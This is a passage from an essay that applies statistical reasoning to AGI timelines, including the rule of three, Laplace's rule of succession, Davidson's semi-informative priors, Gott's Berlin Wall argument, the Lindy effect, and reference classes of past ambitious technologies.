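Strevens admits that this position may go too far, since it implies that failing to find something is never scientific evidence against its existence unless somebody has searched everywhere. He also underrates the value of rough agreement. If scientists' estimates of the chance of missing the fossil range from 1% to 10%, the likelihood ratio is between 10 and 100, and they should all change their minds considerably. If the estimates range from 5% to 95%, the ratio is between about 1 and 20, and the failed search settles little. Estimates of how likely AGI was to have arrived by now are much closer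 to this wider range.

### The pragmatic view

Geologists use arguments from absence even in a field where they expect to find little evidence. They disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics, the movement of the plates of the Earth's crust, began. Many geologists think that blueschist and some other rocks form only where plates move, and these rocks do not appear in the record before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern concludes that the present episode of plate movement began after that. Others reply that older examples have worn away, or that the Earth was then too hot to form them.

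Very old rocks survive so rarely that, by Sober's reasoning, their absence should count for little. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer defends counting it as evidence anyway, on what he calls the Pragmatic View. If geologists provisionally treat the absence as real, they have to examine the assumptions behind it. Stern, for example, argued that erosion had not destroyed the early rocks, because it affects these kinds of rock differently, yet their abundance rises and falls together. His opponents then had to explain the absence in some other way.

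This is a good reason to investigate an absence, but not to believe the conclusion. A detective may make the most progress by assuming that the butler did it, but that assumption doesn't make the butler more likely to be guilty. The investigation could raise the probability if it rules out other explanations. In AI, Lighthill did some of this investigating when he blamed past failures on the combinatorial explosion. His explanation gave later researchers something to test, which a count of the years without success would not have done.

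### Failing to build something

Geologists looking for blueschist want to know whether something was there. People working on AGI are trying to make something rather than find it, and their null result so far is like that of an experiment that has not produced the effect its designers wanted.

A common ancestor guarantees that intermediate animals lived, but it is uncertain whether anyone would find their remains. With AGI, the main uncertainty is whether anyone would have built it by now, even if it is possible. Once somebody had built it, the rest of the world would probably know. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) argues that silence is good evidence when a person relies on a source that keeps track of the matter and would have passed on the news by now. A company might keep a system secret for some months, which makes silence slightly weaker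 evidence about last month than about 1990 but hardly matters over seventy years.

Since failure was certain if AGI is impossible, the likelihood ratio in favour of "impossible" is

1 ÷ (1 − probability of success by now if AGI is possible).

Someone who thinks that AGI, if possible, had a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 gets a ratio of 1.1, while someone who thinks it had a 90% chance gets a ratio of 10. The two can agree on every fact about the history of AI and still get these different ratios.

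AI researchers also can't tell what share of the possible approaches they have tried, as a woman could if she had looked for her keys in nine of her ten rooms. And while searching a room doesn't change where the keys are, a failed approach to AI can leave behind methods and tools that improve the next one's chances.

### The rule of three

If an event, whether a success or a disaster, has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this rule in a 1983 paper for doctors, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal accident. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule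 when reporting operations on more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications.

If the chance of an event is *p* in each trial, the chance that it does not happen in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule's upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this outcome only 5% likely, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. Because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*.

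If each year since 1956 counts as one trial with the same annual chance of success, *n* is 70 and the limit is 3/70, or 4.3% (4.2% by exact calculation). At 95% confidence, seventy years without AGI are therefore compatible with an annual chance of up to about 4%, which amounts to about a one in three chance over ten years. An annual chance of zero fits the record best, as it would have after a single year without AGI.

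The table shows how the strength of the evidence changes with the annual chance.

| Annual chance of success if AGI is possible | Chance of seventy years without AGI | Likelihood ratio in favour of "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 1.07 |
| 1% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 2% | 24% | 4.1 |
| 4% | 5.7% | 17 |
| 10% | 0.06% | about 1,600 |

The absence of AGI since 1956 all but rules out an annual chance of 10%. But it is only weak evidence for "impossible" over "possible at 1% a year", and it can't distinguish "impossible" from "possible at 0.1% a year".

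Few people would commit to one row of the table, and Strevens's point about disagreement applies here. Suppose two people think that, if AGI is possible, its annual chance of arriving is either 4% or 0.1%. The optimist gives 90% of the weight to 4%. Her chance of seeing no AGI by now is 90% × 5.7% + 10% × 93%, or about 14%, so her likelihood ratio is 6.9. The pessimist gives 90% of the weight to 0.1%, and his ratio is 1.2. The absence of AGI so far is much stronger evidence of impossibility for the optimist than for the pessimist, because she thought that absence was less likely if AGI was possible.

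Medical researchers know the mistake of reading too much into a null result. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) complained that doctors call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, as if it had shown that there is none. In one trial they described, of two treatments for bleeding veins, the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, so they had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were consistent with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

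Altman and Bland recommend asking whether a study could have detected an effect before interpreting its failure to find one. If AGI is possible and had a 1% chance of being built each year, seventy years of effort had about an even chance of failing to produce it. That makes the effort a better test than the trial of the bleeding treatments, but still not a strong one.

The rule of three's 4.2% figure is the highest annual chance consistent with the record at a chosen level of confidence, not an estimate of that chance. Nor does it mean there is a 95% probability that the true figure is lower, because that probability depends on what a person believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how large the difference can be. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, radiologists gave a new contrast agent to 167 patients,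 and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. A prior based on that figure gives the next patient a risk of 0.022%, with a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%.

Starting with no opinion does not solve the problem, because statisticians use several different priors to represent ignorance. Winkler and colleagues tried several of these and found that they gave very different answers after a record with no events. The answers differ more when there are fewer trials, and counting each year as a trial gives seventy, compared with 167 patients.

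They also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. If the doctors had used the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false alarm rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. The best estimate of that rate gave her a chance of about 5%. An assumption that was cautious about the test would therefore have understated her risk. Similarly, a government that assumes a 4% annual chance of AGI is being cautious if its concern is being unprepared for AGI, but reckless if it is counting on AGI to pay for its pensions.

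### Asking before the event

Anyone who asks why nobody has built AGI must be asking before it is built. Someone asking in 1960 or 1990 would have seen only failures, and so will someone asking a week before success. This looks like a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes could not have been observed. The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated the idea with a wide-meshed fishing net. The net catches only large fish, however many small ones are in the water, so the catch is no evidence about the small ones.

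The timing of the question explains why there have been no successes, but not why there have been seventy years without one. In another example with invented numbers, AGI is impossible in 20 of 100 possible histories and possible in the other 80. Somebody builds it by 2026 in half of those 80, so people in 60 histories see no AGI in 2026, and it is impossible in 20 of those 60. Seeing no AGI should therefore raise their probability that it is impossible from 20% to 33%, which matches the usual calculation with a likelihood ratio of 2. People in the other 40 histories see AGI and ask a different question, but the observation is still informative because people in 2026 can see whether AGI exists in either case.

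Selection does weaken the evidence when someone chooses a goal because it is still unmet. A critic who lists the things AI can't do will find that all of them have resisted decades of work, because anything AI had achieved would have been left off the list. Chess would have been on it until 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the goal of general intelligence, which McCarthy and his colleagues announced in 1955, before anyone knew how the attempt would go. It does apply to a definition of AGI that somebody wrote last year to exclude the latest system.

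The case is harder if building AGI would have left nobody alive to notice. Philosophers discuss this through the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad. Many expert marksmen fire, all of them miss, and she naturally concludes that they meant to. Sober at first denied that her survival could support this conclusion, since she could not have observed her own death. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, objected that this would rule out obviously correct inferences, and traced the error to treating her survival as background information when working out how likely she was to survive. Before the shots, she knew that she would probably live if the marksmen meant to miss and probably die if they didn't. Sober later changed his mind about the prisoner.

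Research on human extinction contains a similar dispute. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that the record of past catastrophes makes the worst kinds look rarer than they are, because nobody can find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. They called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow". If AGI would have killed everyone, then by the same reasoning survivors would see no AGI however easy it was to build, so its absence would not be evidence that it is hard to build. The philosopher Teruji Thomas and others reject this kind of reasoning. Much like Weisberg, they argue that people also learn that they have survived, which was less likely if the danger was great.

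The critics have the better argument. It would be strange if two people who had read the same history of AI had to draw different conclusions about how hard AGI is to build, but the anthropic shadow seems to require this. Suppose that AGI would have killed everyone, and compare a woman born in 1950 with a man born in 2000. She is like the prisoner, because she was alive for all of the seventy years and could have died in any of them. He wasn't alive for the early years, so a defender of the shadow might say that he can't count them as evidence, although she can.

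Even for someone who accepts the shadow, how much it weakens the evidence depends on how likely AGI would have been to kill everyone. In the hundred histories, suppose that AGI kills everyone in 10% of those where it is built. People then survive in 36 of the 40 histories with AGI. If AGI is possible, the chance that people alive in 2026 see none is 40/76, or 53%, compared with 50% without the shadow. Seeing no AGI then raises the probability that it is impossible from 20% to 32%, compared with 33% without the shadow. If AGI kills everyone in 90% of those histories, the probability rises only to 22%. The shadow therefore removes most of the evidence only for someone who accepts this disputed reasoning and also thinks that AGI, if built, would almost certainly have killed everyone.

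## What past failure says about the remaining wait

Someone who accepts that AGI is possible may still take seventy years without it as a sign that it is far off. Whether she is right depends on the kind of wait. If buses come every fifteen minutes, a passenger who has waited ten should expect one within five. If he has waited ten minutes in an unfamiliar town with no timetable, he may start to suspect that buses there are rare. The same ten minutes should shorten the remaining wait he expects in the first case and lengthen it in the second.

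### The sunrise problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100% even after three days, and as Davidson points out, three sunrises do not justify certainty.

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance *p* of rising each day, and that she doesn't know *p*. Before the first day, she treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. We can picture *p* as a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each day, nature picks another random point on the line, and the sun rises if that point falls below *p*. The sun rises on all of the first *d* days only if *p* is the highest of the *d* + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of this is 1/(*d* + 1). By the same reasoning,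 the chance of *d* + 1 sunrises in a row is 1/(*d* + 2). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the chance of another sunrise after *d* sunrises:

(*d* + 1)/(*d* + 2)

This is the rule of succession. After three sunrises it gives 80%, and after a thousand it gives 99.9%.

The record for AGI consists of failures, so the rule gives the chance of another failure instead. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the chance that it succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After seventy failures this is 1/72, or 1.4%. For the next ten years, we multiply the chances of ten more failures:

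71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or 12%.

### Two problems with the rule

Applied to 1956, before any failures, the same rule puts the chance of success in the first year at 50%. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the chance of AGI within the first ten years is 91%. These figures are too high because the rule ignores what people already knew in 1956, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson argues that this also makes the rule's later forecasts too high, because under the rule the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year.

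His other objection is that the early forecasts depend on the length chosen for each trial. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%. If each trial lasts a month, it rises to 99%. This happens because the rule gives the first trial an even chance of success, however short the trial is.

The length of a trial hardly affects the forecast made in 2026. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is 12.2% with two-year trials and 12.5% with monthly ones. But these forecasts agree only because seventy years of failure now outweigh a very bad first guess. In 1956 the rule would have given a 99% chance of AGI by 2026.

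The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, has the same problem. It puts more weight than Laplace's prior on values of *p* close to 0 or 1, but it also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, and an 82% chance within the first ten.

### Davidson's generalisation

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's work, explains the rule of succession by counting successes and failures. Researchers have had no successes in seventy years, a success rate of 0/70. Using that rate as the probability of success would rule out anything that has not happened yet. Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before calculating the fraction of successes, which gives 1/72.

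Davidson keeps the imaginary trials but changes their number. With one "virtual success" and *N* − 1 "virtual failures", the fraction of successes before research starts is 1/*N*. This is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first unit of effort succeeds. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. Someone who thought in 1956 that a year of research had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI would set *N* to 300.

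Each failed year adds one to the number of trials and nothing to the number of successes, so after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is

1/(*N* + *n*).

The chance that the next year fails is therefore (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). If we multiply the chances of failure for *m* more years, most of the terms cancel as before, leaving (*N* − 1 + *n*)/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*). The chance of success within *m* more years is what remains:

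*m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

At the start, when *n* is zero, this equals 50% for *m* = *N* − 1, so choosing *N* = 300 amounts to thinking in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. Choosing *N* this way also solves the problem with units. Someone who switches from years to months can pick a new *N* that keeps the chance of AGI in the first twenty years at, say, 10%, and the rest of her forecast will hardly change.

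The table applies these formulas to seventy failed years. Its fourth column gives the chance for someone with the same first-trial probability who has seen no failures.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI next year | Chance in the next ten years | Ten-year chance before any failures | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 91% | 71 years |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 169 years |
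| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1,069 years |

Davidson's central choice for the starting annual chance of AGI is 1/300, and he favours the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, based on how long comparable goals have taken. Someone who started at 1/300 in 1956 would now put the chance of AGI in the next ten years at only 2.6%. That figure is low mostly because of the starting estimate, since it would have been 3.2% without the seventy years of failure. Someone who started at 1/370 and had seen no failures would make the same forecast.

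Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who spends ten dry days in a country she knows little about. If she first thought the chance of rain each day was 1 in 2, she should now think it is 1 in 12. If she first thought it was 1 in 50, she should lower it only to 1 in 60, because ten dry days don't surprise someone who expects little rain.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the model's median wait was 299 years in 1956 and is 369 years in 2026. Each failed year adds a year to the remaining wait and so delays the median arrival date by two years. Since 1956, that date has moved from 2255 to 2395. This is a considerable delay, but 299 of the 369 years were already in the forecast in 1956. If someone uses this model to argue from past failure that AGI is centuries away, their conclusion comes mostly from the model's starting assumptions.

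The table gives medians because the chance of very long waits makes the model's average wait infinite. At the start, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the model gives a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000.

### How fast to learn from failure

All these calculations use one virtual success. With *v* virtual successes and the same first-trial probability, the chance of success in the next year becomes

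1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

The number of virtual successes measures how firmly a person holds her first estimate. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen heads half the time has many virtual successes, so ten tails in a row will hardly change her estimate. Someone who has just picked up a bent coin might also start by giving heads an even chance, but she has few virtual successes, so ten tails should change her estimate considerably.

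Davidson works through an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a hundred years of failure. The annual chance falls to 1/1100 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/200 with one, and to 1/110 with ten. He thinks updates as large as the first are an overreaction. Fifty failed years would already have cut the estimate to 1/600, although fifty years without success are not very surprising for a goal with a 1% chance each year. An update that large would make sense if people had known that AGI was either very easy or very hard, since the failures would soon have ruled out "very easy". He thinks the fall to 1/110 is too small. A goal with a 1% chance each year has only a 37% chance of going unmet for a century, so a hundred failures are somewhat surprising and should lower the estimate further. An update that small would make sense if people had known from the start almost exactly how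 hard AGI is, perhaps because they had seen many similar projects.

He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 2.6% to 2.2%. Changing the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 has a much larger effect, raising that chance about sixfold.

### Davidson's conclusion about 2036

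In a March 2021 report, Davidson gave a central estimate of 8% for the chance that AGI would arrive by 2036, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He got about 4% when he counted only calendar years as trials and set the first-trial probability at 1/300. His central estimate is higher mainly because he also measured effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computation, both of which were growing quickly.

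He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance below about 5% needs another reason, such as having thought before research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. His own lowest estimate, 1%, depends mainly on a first-trial probability of 1/1000, which decades of failure barely change.

Past failure affects optimistic forecasts much more than pessimistic ones. In the model with one virtual success, seventy failed years limit the chance of AGI in the next ten years to 12.5%, however easy a person once thought it would be. The record is therefore a good argument against being confident of AGI within ten years only because the goal seems easy. But the model leaves out evidence about what recent systems can do, so the record is a poor argument against forecasts based on that evidence.

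Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, though he accepted that it might be the most important evidence. He asked what a person should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports of how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. In 2021 he thought that this omission made his forecasts for the next few years too high, because the AI systems of the time could not run a company or do scientific research. To allow for this, he recalculated his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 on the assumption that AGI was still absent at the end of 2025, and got 4.6%. The figure falls partly because fewer years would remain before 2036.

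In 2026, the evidence that the woman in isolation lacks may suggest that AGI is closer than past failure alone implies. She would have heard that another year had passed without AGI, but nothing about GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics or any other recent achievement. The 2.6% in the table is a reasonable forecast for her, but people who know what AI systems can now do have much more evidence to use.

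### Three assumptions about the annual chance

In Davidson's model, failure lowers the chance of success in the next year even though the task has not become harder. He explains why with an imaginary red button whose behavior depends on a hidden coin flip. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, each press has a 1% chance. The chance of a pop on the first press is the average of these, 40.5%. If that press is silent, the chance that the coin landed heads falls from 50% to about 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%. The button has not changed, but the silence shows that it is probably the kind that rarely pops.

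Someone who already knows the yearly chance of AGI learns nothing more about that chance from past failures. A player who needs a six from a fair die has a 1 in 6 chance on each roll, however long he has waited. Likewise, if AGI had a known 1/300 chance of arriving each year, its chance of arriving in the next ten years would be 3.3% in 1956, in 2026 and in every other year before it arrived. Davidson notes that his own model approaches this fixed-chance model as the number of virtual successes grows without limit.

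But nobody knows the annual chance of AGI the way a player knows the chance of rolling a six. Davidson imagines that people have tried to build AGI for 10,000 years without success. Someone who still put the chance for the next year at 1/300 would be ignoring very strong evidence that it was lower. Treating the chance as known is still a useful approximation over a few decades if the chance is small.

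Failure can even shorten the expected wait. Suppose AGI was certain to arrive within 100 years of 1956 and was equally likely to arrive in any of those years. In 1956, its chance of arriving in the next ten years was 10%. By 2026, seventy of the hundred years have passed without AGI, so all the probability now falls on the remaining thirty. The chance for the next ten years is now 10/30, or 33%, and the median wait has fallen from 50 years to 15.

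| Assumption | Chance in the next ten years, seen from 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown difficulty, first-trial probability of 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Known annual chance of 1/300 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Certain arrival by 2056, all years equally likely | 10% | 33% |

A deadline like this needs a justification. Davidson considers a deadline set by computation instead of years. Evolution produced human intelligence, so developers may be very likely to have built AGI by the time they have used as much computation as evolution did. He estimates that this amount is twenty tenfold increases above a plausible minimum for AGI. If AGI were certain to arrive somewhere in that range and each increase were equally likely to produce it, the chance for the first would be 5%. After ten increases without AGI, the chance for the next would be 10%.

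Without such a reason, the end date is arbitrary, and the forecast becomes absurd as the date approaches. Someone who had spread the probability evenly over the fifty years from 1956 would have been certain in 2005 that AGI would arrive within a year, and would have had to give up the model when it did not. Davidson similarly objects to using a bell curve for the date of AGI, because far enough past its peak, each additional failure makes success in the following year more likely. He thinks this would be unreasonable after 500 years of sustained effort.

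Suppose that in 1956 a person was unsure which assumption was right, and gave half the weight to unknown difficulty, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and half to the deadline of 2056. She then put the chance of AGI within ten years at 6.6%. Seventy years without AGI had an 81% chance under unknown difficulty and a 30% chance under the deadline, so by 2026 she gives 73% of the weight to unknown difficulty, the more pessimistic assumption. Even so, she now puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 11%, because the deadline, if it is real, is only 30 years away.

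### Gott's argument

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that the timing of his visit wasn't special, so it was equally likely to come at any point in the wall's existence and had a 50% chance of coming in the middle half. If a quarter of the wall's existence had passed, it would last another 24 years, three times its age. If three quarters had passed, it would last about another 2.7 years, a third of its age. He therefore estimated a 50% chance that the wall would last between 2.7 and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, and he published the argument in *Nature* in 1993.

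The same reasoning applies to the period without AGI, provided that this period will end. If 2026 is a random moment in it, there is an even chance that less than half of it has passed, so the median remaining wait is another 70 years, equal to the time already elapsed. There is a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of the period has passed. The 95% interval for the remaining wait therefore runs from about 1.8 years (70/39, if 97.5% has passed) to 2,730 years (70 × 39, if 2.5% has passed).

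This range is too wide to show that AGI is far off. Gott's argument puts the chance that AGI arrives in the next ten years at 10/80, or 12.5%, almost the same as Laplace's rule does. The results are close because, as Davidson observes, expecting something to last about as long again as it already has follows from applying Laplace's rule with time divided into small steps. Gott's argument therefore has the same problem with early forecasts. In 1957, after one year without AGI, it would have given an even chance of AGI by 1958.

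Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to stand for just one more, because most buildings last much longer. He thinks the rule that things will last as long again as they already have usually gives too short a time, since people typically have some reason at the start to expect more than a moment. The rule becomes roughly right once something has lasted far longer than anybody expected, because its age then matters more than the original guess. Seventy years without human-level AI is not nearly long enough for that if someone started with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

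Gott's critics point out that his argument can predict far too long a future. For example, it gives a fourteen-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28. The physicist Carlton Caves offered to bet Gott that certain elderly dogs would not live to twice their age. Caves argued that the argument works only for something with no identifiable timescale of its own, and dogs clearly have one. People disagree about whether AGI has one, so Gott's argument cannot settle how far off it is.

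It is also unclear what it means for 2026 to be a random moment. Gott's argument gives every year equal weight, which leads to a median wait of seventy years, but many more people work on AI now than in 1956. If we instead assume that a researcher in 2026 is equally likely to be at any point in the total research that precedes AGI, there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before the cumulative amount of research doubles. Davidson estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year. At that steady rate, cumulative research would double in less than seven years, so the median wait would be less than seven years too. Assuming that we are at a typical point is not enough to decide which version to use.

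### The Lindy effect

Writers on risk and forecasting often make a similar claim, called the Lindy effect: for things that don't wear out, such as books and ideas, the longer they have lasted, the longer they will probably continue to last. For example, a book that has been in print for a century will probably stay in print longer than one published last year. If the effect applied to AGI, a problem that has gone unsolved for seventy years would probably remain unsolved for many more.

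The effect can arise without anything becoming more durable. Imagine a hundred unsolved problems. Fifty are easy, with a 10% chance of being solved each year, and fifty are hard, with a 1% chance. After twenty years, about 6 of the easy problems and 41 of the hard ones remain. The average annual chance for the unsolved problems has fallen from 5.5% to about 2%, only because most of the easy ones have been solved. If all we know about a problem is that it comes from this collection and has lasted twenty years, it is probably hard.

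This is the same reasoning as with the red button, and it has the same limits. It depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty at the start. If all hundred had a 1% chance of being solved each year, the ones left after twenty years would be no harder than the ones people had solved. The reasoning also assumes that the chance of solving a given problem stays the same, but a new method can make an old problem easier. Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers, had been open for more than 350 years when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. A mathematician in 1980 who relied on the Lindy effect would have expected it to stay open for centuries more, even though methods from newer parts of mathematics would soon make a proof possible. This case is a reason to check whether the tools have changed before relying on a problem's age, though one case does not refute a rule about probabilities.

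### Is research a series of trials?

Laplace's rule and Davidson's version both treat each year as a separate attempt with the same unknown chance of success, but AI research does not work like that. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because there had not been time to complete the necessary steps, and researchers in 2026 start from what earlier researchers discovered.

For this reason, one reader called the method useless in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*. He argued that it makes no sense to treat the "first trial" of AGI as clear-cut, let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later trials. His complaint is fair if that probability is literally the chance that the Dartmouth workshop's first year would end with AGI. It has less force if the probability only expresses how long a person expected the whole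 project to take, which is mostly how Davidson chooses it.

Davidson agrees that equal chances are unrealistic. A simple fix for someone who thinks AGI was out of reach for the first ten years is to start counting failures in 1966. He admits that this is crude, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping in a single year.

His more substantial reply uses models in which AGI requires several things. In the simplest, researchers must complete several independent tasks, in any order, each of unknown difficulty. Suppose there are two tasks, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of completing both within 100 years is about 25%, the same as for a single task with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but less of that probability falls in the early years. The chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 for the single task, and the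 chance in the first ten years is 0.8%, compared with 3.2%. After seventy years without AGI, the two-task model gives a 3.4% chance for the next ten years, compared with 2.6% for the single task. The chance is higher because the two-task model puts more of its probability in later years, and because early failure was more likely under that model and so is weaker evidence that AGI is far off.

Davidson also simulated models in which researchers must complete several steps one after another. With ten steps, the annual chance of AGI starts much lower than in his main model, overtakes the main model's chance after about fifty years, and then stays within a factor of two of it. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same in both models, so the comparison shows only the effect of dividing the work into steps. Someone who thinks that needing many steps makes AGI harder overall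 should also lower that hundred-year chance.

The forecasts are similar because none of these models specifies how many steps researchers have already completed. After several decades, only one step might be left, and knowing how many remain can change the forecast a lot. Suppose that AGI takes three breakthroughs in a fixed order, and that researchers have a known 5% chance each year of making the next one. In 1956 the average wait is 60 years. If researchers have made two of the breakthroughs by 2026, the average remaining wait is 20 years, and if they have made none, it is still 60. Both cases include the same seventy years without AGI, so the number of years alone can't distinguish them.

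A critic who lists three abilities that AI still lacks might use the same kind of model to argue that AGI by 2036 is very unlikely. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by that year if it depends on several independent tasks that researchers tried and failed to do from 1956 to 2020. Even with Laplace's very optimistic starting point of 50% for each task, the chance is 20% if one task remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three do. The chance by 2120 falls less steeply, from 61% to 37% to 22%.

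The forecast is weak because it assumes that the tasks are independent. It would be the same if researchers had already completed 997 of a thousand tasks, because in this model success at one task is no evidence of how hard the others are. But a single advance can help with several tasks, as improvements to language models have done. If the three missing abilities depend on a common cause, such as the amount of data or how systems learn, researchers might achieve them all at about the same time. The critic would need to show that they are separate problems and that researchers have been working on each of them since 1956.

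Davidson's last reply is that his forecasts do not depend on research being a series of trials. The trials are a convenient way to produce a curve of how likely AGI is to arrive at each point. The forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much failure lowers a person's estimate and how fast effort is growing. If those stay the same, he expects any other reasonable curve to change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. He admits that his argument for this is not conclusive, but a factor-of-two error would matter less than the uncertainty about the first-trial probability, which varies by a factor of ten even within his preferred range.

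Davidson allows one exception, which is that a curve could differ much more if it made AGI especially likely, or especially unlikely, from 2020 to 2036. He thought this would be unreasonable for someone who knew only what the isolated woman in his example knows, since nobody in 1956 had grounds to single out those sixteen years. People in 2026 might have such grounds. Someone who thinks that today's methods are close to AGI, and that companies will soon have tested how far those methods can go, has a reason to expect either success in the next few years or a much longer wait. That person's forecast would have a peak in this decade, which Davidson's smooth curve cannot show.

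## How long comparable goals have taken

Davidson's forecast depends mostly on the first-trial probability, the chance of success he assigns to the first year of AI research. He based it on how long people have taken to reach other ambitious goals. The same comparison can show whether seventy years without success is unusual. The failure so far would be a bad sign if goals as large as AGI typically took thirty years, but ordinary if they typically took a century.

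A reference class is a set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new case to base a starting estimate on. Davidson used four reference classes.

### Ambitious technologies

He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. By "feasible" he means that a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible, and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a few decades. He lists examples in *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, and the table gives his dates for them. It counts the history of DNA twice, once up to the discovery of what DNA does and once up to gene editing.

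| Achievement | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, starting before physicists knew of the strong nuclear force | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| Understanding how DNA leads to proteins | 1927–1957 | 30 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| From no powered flight to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose digital computer to three billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
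| Standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| Periodic table, from the first modern list of elements | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| Reading, making and editing DNA | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of US power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

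The median is 75 years and the mean is 78. Six of the eleven goals took longer than 70 years, so the wait for AGI is about average for this list.

The comparison is rough, because the periods don't all start and end at the same stage. For steam, electricity, solar power and the internet, the period ends when the technology is in wide use, but for AGI it would end with the first system that worked. The steam engine's 148 years begin in 1712, when it already worked. The period for flight is too short, because it starts in 1900, a century after people began designing aircraft.

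In Davidson's model, a first-trial probability of 1/76 makes the median wait 75 years. He thinks a naive reading of the list suggests a value between 1/100 and 1/50, and uses 1/50 as his optimistic estimate. His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a hundred years. He chose a value below that range partly because AGI may be harder than anything on the list and may consist of thousands of specialised systems that need separate breakthroughs. He also suspects that fields succeed less often when they fix a goal in advance than when they explore freely. His lower limit is 1/3000, because he thinks it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in a century of work.

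### The projects left off the list

Davidson chose his examples because they had succeeded. A list of achievements omits abandoned projects, so it makes ambitious goals look easier than they are. Davidson cut his conservative estimate by a factor of 3 to allow for this survivorship bias.

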